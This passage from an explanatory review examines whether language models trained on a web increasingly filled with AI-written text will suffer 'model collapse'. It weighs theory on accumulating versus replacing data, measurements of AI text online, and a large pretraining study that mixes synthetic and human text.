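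These conditions are very different from replacement, which produced the most alarming results. Existing web data isn't deleted after a model is trained, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading laboratories already have large collections of human text from before the rise of chatbots. They conclude that test loss will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. They do expect models to lose rare material and perhaps whole kinds of text, but they cannot say how much or how quickly. They also think synthetic data may change how fast models improve with more data.

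The argument is well supported for average loss, which stayed bounded in theory and in small language models when data accumulated. It also relies on a forecast of how developers will behave. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions could change, and that some people may prefer caution because a web full of poor synthetic text would be hard to clean up.

### Three weak points

The human share may fall faster than the theory allows. Some of the guarantees require that the volume of synthetic text not grow too quickly, and the share of AI pages has been rising at an increasing rate. If that share kept growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, AI text would be on half of all pages by about the end of 2029, but a straight line is a poor forecast. A 2022 Europol report, cited by Axios, included an estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, far above any count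 of existing pages. The AI share of new articles in Graphite's data also stopped rising for a time after late 2024.

Keeping old text also does not guarantee that a model will train on much of it. If the pool grows faster than the training budget, each model sees a smaller fraction of the old human text. Loss usually levelled off in the fixed-budget experiments, although Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had proved that it must. Those experiments drew text at random, but a developer can give older text more weight. This protects what people had written by 2022, but it cannot help a model learn about later events, products or changes in language. Human text about those has to come from recent web pages, which contain the most AI text.

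Finally, rare material can disappear even while average loss stays stable. Schaeffer and colleagues use the simple model of repeated copying to argue that total collapse is remote. In that model, the expected number of generations until a single outcome remains grows in proportion to dataset size. They write that with datasets as large as the web, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But under replacement, phrases that occur only once can vanish in the next generation, however large the dataset is, so the time to total collapse indicates little about the time to the first losses. Schaeffer and colleagues also knew of no work that linked the data rules to measures of collapse other than average loss.

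The web already shows signs of less variety. Dolezal and colleagues used embeddings to compare the meanings of websites and found that AI-written or AI-assisted sites were, on average, 33% more similar to one another than other sites. Sites were also more similar overall in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47), though similarity and the amount of AI text could have risen over time for separate reasons. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or uniform style.

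Where AI text appears may matter too. About four fifths of the growth in AI text that Visokay and colleagues measured was on the least connected domains, which include local associations, small businesses and personal sites. These sites plausibly contain many rare facts and unusual wording, so AI text might replace rare human writing faster than its overall share suggests. Nobody appears to have measured this directly.

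### Mixtures at pretraining scale

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* is the largest controlled study of mixing human and synthetic text in pretraining. Researchers at Meta and other institutions trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was an unfiltered English part of Common Crawl. For the main experiments, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like prose, turning them into questions and answers, or writing new textbook chapters from outlines. The researchers compared the models' average loss on 14 kinds of English text and on WikiText-103.

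| Synthetic text | Used alone, compared with web text | Mixed with web text | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rewriting | No clear advantage | Better, with similar results at 33% and 67% synthetic | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | No clear advantage | Better, with similar results at 33% and 67% synthetic | About 50% in small runs, falling to 30% |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse | At 33%, better after about 20 billion tokens; at 67%, worse | Below 5% in small runs, rising with scale |

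When rewritten text made up a third of the training data, a model needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as one trained on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. The best share of rewritten text is known less exactly than "about 30%" suggests. The finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the 30% figure must rely on interpolation or on the separate runs at 33%.

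These results conflict with a simple reading of the theory of strong collapse, in which any constant share of synthetic data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. When the researchers extrapolated their curves to unlimited data and model size, every mixture had a lower predicted final loss than web text alone. The theory assumes that human training examples resemble the test data and that synthetic ones introduce errors. But unfiltered web pages contain so much clutter that rewriting them can remove more errors than it adds. Plain web text matched the word frequencies of the test texts best, so a closer match does not explain the improvement.

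The synthetic text covered a slightly narrower range of words than the web, an early sign of a thinner tail even where average loss improved. Mixtures containing 67% rewritten text were slightly better than those with 33% when the amount of data increased, but slightly worse when the number of parameters increased.

In a separate test that used Llama 3 models to write the training text, text from the 8B model gave better results than text from the 3B model, but the 70B model brought no further gain, and its clear rewriting was less useful. This is some reason to doubt that web text will become harmless merely because the models writing it improve.

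The experiments are small by industrial standards, since Llama 3 trained on 75 times as many tokens as the largest run. They also covered only one round of synthetic text, with a known source and known prompts. They show that a developer can benefit from adding selected synthetic text to human text once, but they do not test what happens when the model that generates the next round of text is trained on that mixture.

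### What developers disclose

Developers also report using synthetic text in training. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Microsoft's Phi models were the first production models to use textbook-style synthetic text in pretraining. Phi-4's developers argued in 2024 that such text particularly helps reasoning when the training budget is large and ordinary web text no longer adds much. They also acknowledged that it can weaken a model's factual grounding and make it more likely to invent things. In 2025, Meta described a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and later refinement, in which a model learns from synthetic reasoning examples.

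Synthetic data is more established in post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on this stage, because developers mostly generate new data for it or collect data from interactive environments. Unlabelled AI text from the web is therefore most likely to enter during pretraining.

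A developer can disclose all the synthetic text it deliberately used for training and still not know how much more came from web pages written by other companies' chatbots. The two kinds of text also differ in ways that matter for collapse. Developers choose the source, prompts and filters for their own synthetic data, and can remove a batch that makes the model worse. On the web, millions of people choose what to publish for other reasons, such as attracting visitors from search engines. They often edit a text or discard a bad answer before publishing, so synthetic web pages are not raw samples from a model either.

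### What continued progress can and cannot show

Frontier models have continued to improve as synthetic text became common on the web and in developers' own datasets, so training on some synthetic text does not necessarily ruin a model soon. This is consistent with the mixture experiments, in which selected synthetic text helped.

The continued improvement of models trained on today's web is weak evidence that they would resist recursive training without selection. Developers add computing power, improve their methods and discard failed training runs, and any of these could hide a loss caused by AI text. A model could also improve at mathematics and programming, where tests can reject wrong answers, while its knowledge of obscure subjects shrinks. No laboratory deletes its human text, so the models on the market have not been trained under the conditions in which collapse was most severe.

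Dolezal and colleagues argue that the amount of AI text online has turned collapse from a theoretical risk into an "empirical concern". But they measured web pages, not models trained on them. To show that web text had caused collapse in a deployed model, researchers would have to rule out other causes of a decline, such as changes in post-training or a switch to a cheaper version. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on recent web text and one on the same text with AI-written pages replaced by human pages on similar subjects. Researchers could then compare the models on rare facts and variety of output, as well as average loss. Repeating the test with later snapshots of the web would show whether any gap was growing.
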